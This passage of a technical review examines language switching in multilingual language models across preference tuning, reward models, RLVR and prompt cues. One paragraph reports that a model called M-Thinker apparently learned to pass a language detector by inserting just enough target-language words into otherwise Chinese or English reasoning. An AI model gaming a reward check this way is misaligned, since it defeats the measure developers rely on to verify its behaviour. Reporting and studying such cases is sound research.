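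This is the strongest evidence that preference tuning can increase language switching, because the algorithm is known, the stages are consecutive, and the rate quadrupled at the DPO stage. It also fits the theory better than Command R's English words do. Most training pairs probably don't have Cyrillic fragments in Korean text in either answer, so these fragments could gain probability when DPO makes both answers less likely.

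The comparison still does not prove that the DPO loss is responsible. The data changed along with the loss, and the DPO pairs could have contained stray characters. The table also counts affected replies rather than affected words, so a version that writes longer replies has more chances to fail in each one. Oh and colleagues did not check whether the probabilities of the chosen answers had fallen.

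The Qwen results suggest that preference tuning is neither sufficient nor necessary for frequent intrusions. Qwen 2.5 Instruct was preference-tuned, but its rate was only 2.00%, about the same as OLMo's after SFT alone. QwQ, a reasoning model that Oh and colleagues list as trained with RLVR, had a rate almost as high as the finished OLMo assistant's. All three Qwen models had very few intrusions on questions with English grammar.

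OLMo's DPO version answered in the wrong language more than 40% of the time when the question had English grammar, so intrusions were a minor problem by comparison. When the question had Korean grammar, it almost always answered in Korean, and intrusions were the more common error. A user may find a few Cyrillic letters in the middle of a Korean word harder to understand than a complete answer in English.

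### Training on pairs that contrast languages

All of this concerns general preference data, where both answers are probably in the same language most of the time. Developers can also build pairs in which only the chosen answer is in the right language. DPO then trains the choice of language directly.

Suppose two Korean answers share their first 20 tokens, after which the chosen one continues in Korean and the rejected one switches to English. The log-probabilities of the shared tokens appear in both halves of the formula and cancel. The loss therefore depends only on the tokens from the 21st onward, and the 21st token of the rejected answer is its confusion point. If the rejected answer is entirely in English, the contrast begins at the first token.

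*Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* tested this idea with a related method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). ORPO combines ordinary SFT on the chosen answer with a penalty that depends on how likely the rejected answer is relative to the chosen one. The SFT term directly trains the model to make the chosen answer more likely, and DPO has no such term.

The researchers used about 10,000 Korean prompts, each with a chosen answer in Korean and a rejected answer in English. For a prompt about preparing for a trip, both answers gave the same advice about snacks, routes and light packing. They trained two small assistants, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo2-7B, on these data for three rounds. For comparison, they trained other versions with DPO, and others with SFT on the Korean answers alone. Each version then answered 1,000 prompts three times.

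The table shows the percentage of OLMo2-7B replies, at each of three temperatures, in which more than 90% of sentences were Korean. A sentence counts as Korean if at least 90% of its tokens are Korean.

| Temperature | Original assistant | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
| 1.0 | 46.0 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

ORPO nearly eliminated language switching, even at a temperature where the original assistant almost never stayed in Korean. Stray words from other languages also became rare, with the share of Korean tokens rising from 95.8% to 99.98% at a temperature of 1.0. Accuracy on a Korean multiple-choice test did not drop noticeably.

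SFT alone did as well as ORPO, although the researchers credit the penalty on wrong-language answers. The two methods' results match to the decimal place at all three temperatures, and for SmolLM2 they never differ by more than 0.2 points on this measure. Training on good Korean answers was evidently enough, and the rejected English answers barely changed the model's actual replies.

The penalty did change the probabilities behind those replies. The researchers measured the probability each version assigned to correct Korean answers and to language-mixed ones, none of which were in its training data. ORPO produced the largest gap between the two. The larger gap might protect the model in harder situations than those tested, but the study does not show that it does.

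DPO also reduced switching in OLMo2, though by much less than SFT. For SmolLM2, it made no real difference at a temperature of 0.7 (92.3%, compared with 92.6% for the original) but helped at higher temperatures. DPO's loss does not require the chosen answer to become more likely, so one would expect a weaker result. But the researchers did not investigate the reason, and the DPO runs also used a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the model) and a smaller batch size, which may partly explain the difference.

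DPO has produced larger improvements in speech recognition. *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (Nguyen, Won and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take a recording and a written request as input. The models had to transcribe speakers who mix English and Mandarin, so a correct transcript contains both languages. The models often translated everything into one language, left one language out, or repeated the same words hundreds of times. In one recording, the speaker said "we should all" in Chinese and then "pursue a healthy lifestyle" in English, and the model wrote the entire sentence in Chinese.

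The researchers used the DPO loss given above, with the recording and the request as the prompt. The chosen answer was the accurate transcript, and the rejected answer was a flawed version written by Qwen3-32B. In 80% of the pairs, the model had translated all of the English into Chinese or all of the Chinese into English. In the other 20%, it had translated only a short part, such as the word "boring" in an English sentence. The 100,766 pairs covered about 567 hours of audio. Most recordings were English and Chinese clips that the researchers had joined together, and about 14% of the pairs came from real conversations.

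They trained three models and measured the mixed error rate, which counts mistakes in Chinese characters and English words. The table shows this rate in percent before and after DPO. SEAME is a collection of conversations from Singapore and Malaysia that they did not use for training, and it has two test sets.

| Model | Joined clips | Real conversations | SEAME dev_man | SEAME dev_sge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
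| MERaLiON-2-3B | 32.0 → 30.4 | 25.4 → 22.6 | 25.8 → 25.6 | 32.4 → 31.8 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 71.0 → 7.4 | 49.6 → 10.7 | 52.0 → 46.6 | 70.0 → 61.1 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 44.7 → 42.1 | 38.9 → 31.4 | 72.9 → 58.3 | 95.1 → 85.5 |

All twelve results improved, but by very different amounts. Microsoft's Phi-4 made about a tenth as many errors as before on joined clips, but its error rate on the unfamiliar SEAME recordings fell by only 10% to 13%. Some of the larger gain may come from learning to handle joined clips, which are artificial. MERaLiON, which had already been trained on a lot of mixed speech during SFT, hardly improved on SEAME. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such models often have the ability to transcribe mixed speech and that DPO brings it out.

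The error rate measures language switching only indirectly, because it also counts misheard words and endless repetition. The researchers did not report how often each model translated speech before and after training. Instead, they read examples, in which the DPO versions kept both languages more often.

By the reasoning of Razin and colleagues, pairs that differ in a single translated word could have been risky. "Boring" and its Chinese equivalent mean nearly the same thing, so both might have lost probability to some unrelated word. The results show no sign that this happened on a large scale, possibly because most pairs contrasted much longer passages. Oh and colleagues also improved OLMo's choice of reply language with DPO on pairs of this kind, even though the same model had shown more intrusions after general DPO.

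The speech study did not include a model trained with SFT on the same accurate transcripts. SFT worked better than DPO in the Korean experiment, so the improvements in transcription may come more from the correct examples than from the contrast with the flawed ones.

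## When the reward does not register the language of the answer

DPO trains an assistant directly on pairs of answers. Many developers instead train the assistant with a reward from a reward model, an AI judge or a program that checks the answer. If the reward does not depend on the answer's language, this training does not directly encourage the assistant to stay in the user's language.

### What a reward model learns from pairs

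Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the scores of two answers into a prediction of which one a judge will prefer. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is:

P = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Training minimizes −log P over pairs in which a judge preferred y⁺. This raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

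To find out what this teaches about language, split the score into two parts:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + m × L(x, y)

The first part, q, is the quality of the content. L is 1 if the answer is in the expected language and 0 if it is not, and m is the bonus for using the expected language. The difference between the two scores is then:

q(x, y⁺) − q(x, y⁻) + m × [L(x, y⁺) − L(x, y⁻)]

If both answers are in the same language, L is the same for both and the part in square brackets is zero. The loss then doesn't depend on m, so the reward model cannot learn m from these pairs. Suppose two Korean answers to a Korean question have qualities of 2.0 and 1.2. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is σ(0.8), or 69%, whether m is 0, 3 or −3. With m at −3, the reward model would fit these pairs equally well, even though it would favor English answers to Korean questions.

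The same cancellation removes any other term that depends only on the prompt and the language of the answer, but it does not remove the effect of stray words from another language. If one of two Korean answers contains a few English words and the judge marks it down for them, the reward model learns something about language from that pair.

Adding more languages to the training data does not necessarily help. *The Language Barrier* (2024), a study of safety in different languages, built a multilingual reward model from English preference data by translating each prompt and both of its answers. Although the translated data covers many languages, both answers in each pair are still in the same language.

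A real reward model is a language model adapted to produce scores, with no separate setting for m, so it may already favor some languages because of its earlier training. The derivation proves only that same-language pairs do not determine this preference.

Such a reward model can still be useful. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) had two small multilingual assistants write 64 answers to each prompt, then built DPO pairs using scores from a reward model whose preference data was entirely in English. On open-ended prompts in various languages, the tuned assistants beat the originals in 28 of 30 comparisons. The researchers argue that DPO needs only a reliable ranking within each language, so scores need not be comparable between languages. They also checked that their multilingual pairs did not simply choose English answers and reject the others, which would have taught the assistants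 to favor English.

### How a small difference in reward can grow

With the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, training on a reward tries to maximize the following for a single prompt:

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))]

The sum runs over all possible answers. π and π₀ are the current and starting probabilities, as in the DPO loss, and β is now the weight of the penalty. To find the optimum, define a new set of probabilities:

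π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the first formula gives:

β × log Z − β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) ÷ π\*(y))

The first term does not depend on the assistant. The sum in the second term is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets are identical, so the expression is largest when π equals π\*.

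At this optimum, the odds of one answer over another are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). Suppose that English answers to a Korean question score 0.5 higher than Korean ones, that scores don't otherwise vary, and that β is 0.1. The odds of an English reply then rise by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. If the starting model replied in English 0.1% of the time, the trained model would do so about 13% of the time.

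This calculation is only illustrative, because the 0.5 is an invented figure and reward models use different scales. The result is also very sensitive to the penalty. The share of English replies would be 96% with β at 0.05 and 0.3% with β at 0.5. Real training also stops before the optimum. It uses only answers the model writes, so it has few chances to reinforce English replies if the model produces them once in a thousand attempts.

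If the reward were equal for both languages, the share of English replies would stay at 0.1%, so a reward that ignores language does not cause switching by itself. But many models write more accurate or more detailed answers in English, so a reward for quality alone could still favor English.

### Do reward models and AI judges penalize the wrong language?

There is little direct evidence on this question. The closest test is part of *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models and AI judges. The test contains 1,203 pairs of answers in seven languages. GPT-4o wrote the answers, which the researchers then revised or discarded. GPT-4o made the worse answer in each pair by inserting words from other languages into the good one, and the researchers checked that the errors were convincing.

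Five reward models scored the clean answer above the one with stray words in 71% to 88% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. They had evidently acquired some preference for consistent language, from either their base models or their preference data. But even the best model scored the answer with stray words higher in about one pair in eight.

The results for AI judges ranged more widely, from 54% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 98% for Self-Taught-Evaluator, a 70B model trained to judge answers. General ability predicted these scores poorly, since GPT-4o scored 69% and an older version of GPT-4 scored 83%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The test also covers only stray words, which make a sentence awkward as well as multilingual. An English answer to a Korean question can be fluent, so an evaluator that penalizes awkward sentences could still give it full marks.

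Two studies from 2026 compared complete answers in different languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI judges multiple-choice questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. To gauge preference for English, they measured how much more accurate each judge was when the correct answer was in English.

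When the question was in English, most judges favored English answers. That preference would be desirable in an assistant's training, because an English question normally calls for an English answer. The judges disagreed on questions in other languages, which are more informative. Aya Expanse 32B, a multilingual model from Cohere, almost always favored English, while M-Prometheus 14B, a model trained for multilingual judging, almost always favored the language of the question. For other judges, the preference depended on the language.

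A reward based on Aya's choices could therefore teach an assistant to reply in English to prompts in other languages. But the researchers had told every judge to ignore the language of the answers, so the study does not show how the judges would choose if they could penalize answers in the wrong language. The answers were also short multiple-choice options, not full replies.

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) compared 419 good English answers with their Chinese translations. Four judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. DeepSeek V4 Flash declared a tie 97.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 95.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 92.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 82.3%. When they chose a winner, all four picked the Chinese version more often. Claude preferred the Chinese version in 15.0% of comparisons and the English version in 2.6%.

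These ties are evidence against a universal preference for English. But a tie is the wrong result for training an assistant, because the user expected one of the two languages. These judges, too, had instructions not to favor a language, which may explain the ties.

Yin also translated entire comparisons, including the question and both answers, into Chinese or a mixture of Chinese and English. This changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of the verdicts, and all four judges were most accurate in English. Swapping the order of two English answers changed the verdict about as often, 12.1% of the time on average.

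Scores for single answers also vary by language and, perhaps unexpectedly, can be higher for languages that are less common on the web. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four reward models and four AI judges on the same questions and answers in 23 languages. The judges scored Hindi and Hebrew versions about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, than Italian, French and Spanish ones. The reward models gave English the lowest average score, and their scores tended to be higher for languages that are rarer on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

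The usual test of a reward model, whether it ranks the better of two answers higher, does not show whether its scores are comparable between languages. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that a model can rank answers well within each language even when they are not. For example, the reward model Skywork correctly ranked two answers to a loaded question about free speech in both English and Ukrainian, but it gave the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

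Zhou, Resck and colleagues warn that an assistant might learn to earn more reward by changing language. Their experiment doesn't test this, because each question and its answer were in the same language. The higher score could depend on the language of the question, which the assistant cannot change. If it depends on the language of the answer, these reward models would push an assistant away from English. In earlier research, Son and colleagues instead found that evaluators gave good answers lower scores, and bad answers higher ones, in languages with little training data.

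None of these tests compares a reward model's scores for equally good Korean and English answers to the same Korean question. That experiment would show whether the 0.5 in the illustration is realistic and which answer scores higher. A simple precaution for AI judges is to name the expected language in their instructions. *M-RewardBench* (2024), the translated benchmark that Zhou, Resck and colleagues used, does this.

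### Better refusals in worse Hausa?

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, studied how preference tuning affects whether a model refuses a request and which language it refuses in. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety prompts into Hausa, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and people corrected 3,000 of the translations. Both answers in each pair were in Hausa, so the pairs did not reward Hausa over another language.

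The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the preferred answers, then applied DPO. They tested each version on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In the table, false refusals are the percentage of harmless prompts the model refused. Quality is a score from 0 to 100 for the language of the model's replies to harmful prompts.

| Version | False refusals | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 9.6 | 2.1 |
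| SFT on corrected data | 40.5 | 23.8 |
| SFT, then DPO on corrected data | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| SFT on all data | 24.5 | 35.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on all data | 11.0 | 3.6 |

After DPO, the model refused far fewer harmless requests, but its language quality collapsed. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse in fluent Hausa from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. They attribute the drop in quality to DPO's loss function, which rewards the preferred answer only relative to the rejected one.

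The grading makes this conclusion doubtful. A single AI judge, Google's Gemini, assigned every score, and no native speakers checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that AI judges' labels differed from people's by more than 5% in six of ten languages. Gemini also rated each reply high, medium or low on a single scale that covered choice of language, grammar, coherence, politeness and relevance. A low rating could therefore mean that the reply contained Chinese text, was written in garbled Hausa or ignored the question.

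The labels for refusals are also unreliable. By Gemini's count, all five versions refused every harmful request. But when asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original assistant and both DPO versions rambled about the shop without refusing. Gemini's instructions were to count any harmless reply as safe, so incoherent replies passed.

When asked a harmless question about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, the same three versions switched to Chinese after the first word. Gemini labeled those replies as refusals, so the false-refusal rate counts at least some language switches as refusals. The two SFT versions answered in Hausa but described *dahu* as an organization, and Gemini rated both replies as helpful and high-quality.

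The DPO versions resemble the original assistant in almost every respect, including much of the wording of their sample replies. DPO may have undone most of what SFT taught, but the same pattern would appear if the DPO runs had accidentally started from the original assistant instead of the SFT version. Testing the saved models could settle which explanation is right. Until then, the study is weak evidence that DPO damages a model's Hausa, and weaker evidence that it improves decisions about refusing.

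### Rewards for correct answers

RLVR uses a program to check the final answer, so a correct solution earns the same reward in Korean as in English. Language can still affect the reward indirectly if the model solves more problems in one language than in another.

The formula for the optimum shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model writes 30 of 100 solutions to Korean problems in English and the rest in Korean, and that 80% of the English solutions and 60% of the Korean ones are correct, giving 24 correct solutions in English and 42 in Korean. With a small β, training nearly eliminates the wrong solutions and raises the probability of all the correct ones by the same factor. The English share of solutions therefore rises modestly, from 30% to about 36% (24 of 66). Oh and colleagues suspected this kind of shift when RLVR versions of their models moved back toward English.

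Some developers omit the drift penalty. Without it, any model that always reaches the correct answer earns the maximum reward, whether it writes in Korean, English or a mixture of the two. Which of these the model ends up using depends on its starting point and on which solutions it happened to try during training.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model drifted into mixed languages during reinforcement learning that did not constrain its language. DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt, which slightly reduced the model's performance.

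That reward concerned the reasoning a model writes before its reply, which many products hide or summarize. If a user asks a question in Greek and gets a Greek answer, English reasoning is not unrequested language switching, so measuring the language of the reasoning does not measure switching in replies. English reasoning can still matter to users who want to check it, and a model that reasons in one language might carry some of that language over into the reply.

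The loss of accuracy from reasoning in the user's language is also uncertain. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) used a prompting technique to raise the share of reasoning in the requested language from about 45–50% to over 90%. Accuracy fell, and English reasoning gave better results even for questions in other languages. Larger models lost less accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first found a similar disadvantage, of 17.5 points, for a model they had trained to reason in Greek. When they compared identical questions and kept the answer language the same, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The loss may therefore depend on how well a model has learned to reason in the language.

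### Rewarding the right language

*Think Natively* (2025) uses a program to detect the languages in the model's reasoning and reply. The model gets a reward of 0 if both are entirely in the language of the question, and −1 otherwise. Because the model usually reasons better in English, a second reward encourages reasoning that agrees with its English reasoning on the same problem.

Same-language pairs leave the bonus for using the target language undetermined. The consistency reward supplies it, but depends on the accuracy of the language detector. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, a model trained with both kinds of reward. Its reasoning often passed the detector despite containing many Chinese and English words. The researchers suggest that the model learned to use its stronger English and Chinese reasoning while including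 just enough of the target language to pass.

A similar problem occurs in translation, where users do see the text. *Mending the Holes* (2026) describes training a translation model with a reward from a program that estimates quality. The program sometimes gave high scores to very bad translations, so the researchers added a reward for matching each word of the source. That reward gave too much credit for copying source words unchanged, which could lead to translations in mixed languages, so they added a third reward that is positive only if GlotLID identifies the translation as being in the target language.

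A translation request names the target language, so this check is straightforward. The rule in *Think Natively* is riskier for a general assistant because it always requires a reply in the language of the question. If a user asks in English for a poem in Korean, the correct reply would earn −1. This hardly matters for mathematics problems, but a developer who applied the rule to all requests would train the assistant to ignore users who ask for a reply in another language.

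### A model that ignores language instructions

Kirouane and Petrocheilos observed a fault of this kind in hidden reasoning. They started with open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Nvidia, which never reasoned in Greek when given 1,000 Greek questions. After SFT on Greek questions with Greek reasoning, the models reasoned in Greek about 98% of the time.

When researchers gave the fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 1,000 Greek questions with an explicit instruction to reason in English, it never complied and followed the language of the question instead. It could still reason in English, and did so on 99.3% of English questions. The original model had a milder version of the opposite fault. When told to reason in Greek, it never did so fully, and it used English 72% of the time.

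SFT on one language was enough to cause this, without any reward. To fix it, the researchers trained new versions on pairs that matched each Greek problem and its Greek reasoning with the English original and its English reasoning. Qwen then followed the instruction to reason in English 44.8% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B followed it 62.5% of the time, and two Nvidia models never did. In the other direction, all four followed an instruction to reason in Greek about an English question at least 83.7% of the time.

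The remedy did not help every model. GPT-OSS obeyed less often after training on matched pairs than after the earlier Greek-only training, when it had obeyed 95% of the time. The researchers have no explanation for the differences between models.

They next used RLVR to train four copies of the matched version of Qwen, each with a different reward, on 2,000 prompts with eight attempts at each and no drift penalty. One copy received random rewards as a control, so the content of the reward could not explain any change in it. The table shows, in percent, how often each copy reasoned in Greek about Greek questions without a language instruction, and how often it followed an instruction to use the other language.

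| Reward | Greek by default | Obeys "reason in English" | Obeys "reason in Greek" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 98.0 | 44.8 | 83.7 |
| Random | 98.1 | 44.1 | 83.8 |
| Correct answer, format and finishing in time | 98.2 | 48.8 | 84.7 |
| The same, plus language consistency | 98.0 | 45.9 | 84.5 |
| The same, plus obeying language instructions | 98.3 | 53.9 | 85.7 |

Rewarding obedience increased it by 9.1 points. Before training, the researchers had decided to call the behavior trainable only if it rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%, so the result fell short. They trained each copy only once, but the random copy barely changed, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

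The copy with the ordinary consistency reward obeyed slightly less often than the one without it, by 2.9 points. This could mean that rewarding consistency makes a model less likely to change language on request, even though the researchers had set the reward to treat the requested language as correct whenever a prompt named one. However, with 1,000 questions per test, the difference could be noise.

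A reward that ignored language did not push Qwen back toward English either. The copy rewarded only for correct, complete and properly formatted answers still reasoned in Greek 98.2% of the time. One likely reason is that the model already reasoned in Greek 98% of the time before this training. If it kept to that rate during training, all eight attempts at a Greek question would have been in Greek about 85% of the time, leaving no English reasoning to reinforce. The run was also short. A model that starts with a more even mix of languages, or trains for much longer, could drift further.

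## How models guess the user's language from the prompt

Training influences how strongly a model favors each language, but the language of a particular reply also depends on the prompt. If the prompt doesn't name a language, the model can infer it only from the words, the grammar and any earlier messages. Models can respond to hints that a human reader would barely notice but miss others that most readers would find obvious.

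### A Russian reply to an English message

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its tests of the model, gives the example of a user in distress who was drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room. The user couldn't sleep and felt like dying, but wondered who would take care of their mother. The model answered in Russian. Customers who tried early versions also reported occasional language switches.

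To find out when the model settled on Russian, the researchers examined its internal state at each token with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this state down into recurring patterns called features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which it is active and the tokens it makes more likely. One feature that made "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely became active at the word "next", where the user mentioned the next room, before the word "vodka" appeared in the message.

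The researchers also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to take an internal state as input and describe it in English. From the state at the word "next", the oracle wrongly described the text as opening with Russian. From the state at "sitting", a few words later, it described "a user message in broken English, likely translated from Russian", although the English was informal rather than broken.

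The researchers then ran the oracle on every token of five conversations in which the model had switched, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the model wrote anything in it, so an unlucky draw during sampling can't explain these switches. But because all five conversations contained a switch, they don't show how often the model represented a foreign language internally and still replied in English.

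### The faulty training examples

Anthropic's February report did not name a cause. Three months later, company researchers Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) suggested one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Signs of Russian appeared before any plausible cue in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some prompts in the SFT data had been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language, and they later found training examples that fit this description.

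Such examples would teach a model to look for traces of another language in English text, because those traces predict the language of the answer. Suppose that one in 1,000 English prompts in the training data has a Russian answer, and that a certain turn of phrase is 100 times as common in those prompts as in the others. Among prompts with that phrase, the share with a Russian answer is:

(0.001 × 100) ÷ (0.001 × 100 + 0.999) ≈ 9%

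A model that learned these invented proportions would answer almost every English prompt in English, but switch to Russian about one time in eleven when the phrase appeared. A small number of faulty examples could therefore cause rare switches that seem to depend on who is writing.

A simpler possibility is that the model recognized the message about the sleeping mother from its opening words, without inferring anything about the user. This could have happened if the message or a close variant was among the faulty examples. The champagne test doesn't rule this out, since it left the opening unchanged.

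Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that the faulty data caused the switching. The paper's evidence is a little weaker than that claim. The researchers found the examples their explanation predicted, which is good support for it, but they do not report retraining the model without those examples, which would be the conclusive test. If their explanation is right, the fault lies in SFT, and the case is not evidence that preference tuning causes language switching.

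### How far to trust the descriptions

The tool in the May paper appears to be February's activation oracle under a new name, so the two publications describe one investigation. The tool has two parts. A verbalizer turns an internal state into a written description, and a reconstructor tries to recover the state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery, which the researchers score as:

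1 − (average squared error of the recovered state ÷ average squared distance of states from their mean)

A score of 0 means a tool does no better than always guessing the mean state, and 1 is perfect. The tools in the paper scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify a state without correctly explaining what the state does. In the case of the Russian reply, the phrase "likely translated from Russian" might help the reconstructor find the right state even if that state encoded only a plan to write in Russian and no belief about the user. The finding that the reply's language was present early is consistent with either such a plan or a guess about the user's origin.

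*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another objection, that such a tool may just rewrite the text near the token. That is unlikely here because the text up to "next" was six English words about a sleeping mother, and rewriting them would not produce a reference to Russian. The sparse autoencoder, which is much simpler and less able to produce unsupported content, also pointed to Russia at the same word.

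Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain false details. They found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated across many tokens were more likely to be true. The foreign language was a persistent theme in all five conversations, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. However, the researchers could check reliability only for claims about the text, not about the model's reasoning.

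They ran a more direct test on a different example, in which the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both descriptions back into internal states, and added the difference to the model's own state. The rhyme changed about half the time. Changing "Russian" to "English" in the same way would show whether the early signs of Russian controlled the language of the reply.

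### English questions with a few foreign words

A prompt that mixes languages contains a hint about the user, but models can give it too much weight. Oh and colleagues tested five assistants on questions with English grammar and a few foreign nouns, which the assistants were expected to answer in English. The table shows the percentage of replies in English.

| Model | Korean words | Chinese words | Indonesian words |
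|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 68.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 (SFT and DPO) | 57.4 | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 44.4 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives figures for Korean that are up to 3.5 points lower.)

These models reliably use the language a prompt names, so the errors must come from guessing wrong when the prompt doesn't name one. Greater general ability didn't prevent these errors. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, the two commercial models, did worst on the questions with Korean words.

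The models rarely made the opposite error. When the grammar was Korean and the inserted words were English, every model replied in Korean at least 97% of the time. Oh and colleagues suspect that mixed-language prompts in the training data are mostly paired with non-English answers. A model trained on such data would learn to associate a Korean noun in an English sentence with a Korean reply, much as Claude may have learned to associate traces of Russian with a Russian reply.

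Replying in Korean is more reasonable than Claude's reply in Russian, since someone who uses Korean nouns in an English question can probably read some Korean. But the annotators, who knew at least basic Korean, still expected a reply in English.

Most of the wrong replies started in the wrong language, and the models rarely switched to the right one partway. In one of the exceptions, GPT-5.1 was asked a question in English about advances in AI, with the words for "healthcare" and "finance" in Korean. It wrote an opening sentence in English and then continued under Korean headings.

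The models also struggled when an instruction and a text were in different languages, with overall pass rates between 57.9% and 68.0%. They again did much worse when the answer should have been in English, even if the instruction was in English too. Many of these prompts failed whether the instruction came before or after the text.

### Script, word order and grammar

Oh and colleagues found that, among questions with English grammar, Korean replies became more common as the share of Korean characters rose. All the models were also significantly more likely to reply in the language of the last word, whatever its role in the sentence. The language of the first word had no comparable effect.

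A question that ends in a Korean noun could therefore get a Korean answer even if the same question, reworded to end in English, would not. The last word is a poor basis for choosing a language because it often depends on the question's topic. These are correlations, though, and questions that end in Korean may also contain more Korean overall. Moving the same word around within a question would separate the two effects.

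Script can't be the only cue. Indonesian uses the same alphabet as English, yet GPT-5.1 answered in English only 16.9% of the time when a question contained Indonesian words, so it must have recognized the words themselves.

Nor does the analysis show that models ignore grammar, because every question in it had English grammar. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, tested the effect of grammar on ten models' internal states. One question asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. In one version the grammar was English and the title Korean, and in another the grammar was Korean and the title English. For each mixed version, the researchers calculated:

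anchor bias = similarity to the all-English version − similarity to the version in the other language

The similarity is a normalized cosine between the model's average internal states for the two versions. A positive result means the model represents the mixed question more like the English one.

Across nine languages paired with English, the bias averaged +0.25 with English grammar and −0.32 with the other language's grammar. Sentences with English grammar usually contain more English words, so the researchers repeated the comparison for two models using only questions in which 40% to 60% of the tokens were English, and the difference remained large. When they kept the words the same and changed their order, the language of the words determined whether the bias was positive or negative, and the grammar affected only its size.

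Models therefore register grammar, but vocabulary also has a strong influence. Park and colleagues measured internal states and the accuracy of answers, not the language of replies, and their models were different from those Oh and colleagues tested. Together, the studies suggest that a model can contain information about the matrix language without using it to choose the language of its reply.

### Asking the model to decide first

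Making models reason about the language first did not reliably help them choose the right one. Oh and colleagues told each model to name the language it should use, briefly explain the choice and then answer. This made most models worse on the mixed sentences, though Gemini 3 Pro improved. With the instruction and text separate, most models improved when the expected language was English and got worse when it was Korean, while GPT-5.1 showed the reverse.

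On average, over 92% of the answers were in the language the model had just chosen. Most errors therefore came from the model choosing the wrong language. For one combination of model and prompt type, however, only 58.7% of answers were in the chosen language.

The researchers next used a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, to explain how to find the matrix language and tell the model to answer in it. A longer version added four sample questions and answers. The table shows the percentage of English replies to questions with English grammar and Korean words.

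| Model | No rules | Rules | Rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.7 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.4 | 41.5 | 16.7 |
| EXAONE 4 | 52.3 | 45.7 | 48.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 (SFT and DPO) | 57.4 | 34.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 75.2 | 26.0 | 2.7 |

The rules nearly solved the problem for Gemini but made it much worse for Qwen, which had been the best model without them. Qwen's drop is also hard to explain by the share of each script in the prompt. The rules were a long passage of English, so a model that counted characters across the whole prompt should have moved toward English.

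Perhaps mentioning mixed languages drew the model's attention to the Korean words, or the linguistic terms were too difficult for it to apply. A plainer rule might work better. The rules also helped Gemini only with mixed sentences. When a Korean instruction came with an English text, its pass rate fell from 69.8% without the rules to 66.6% with them.

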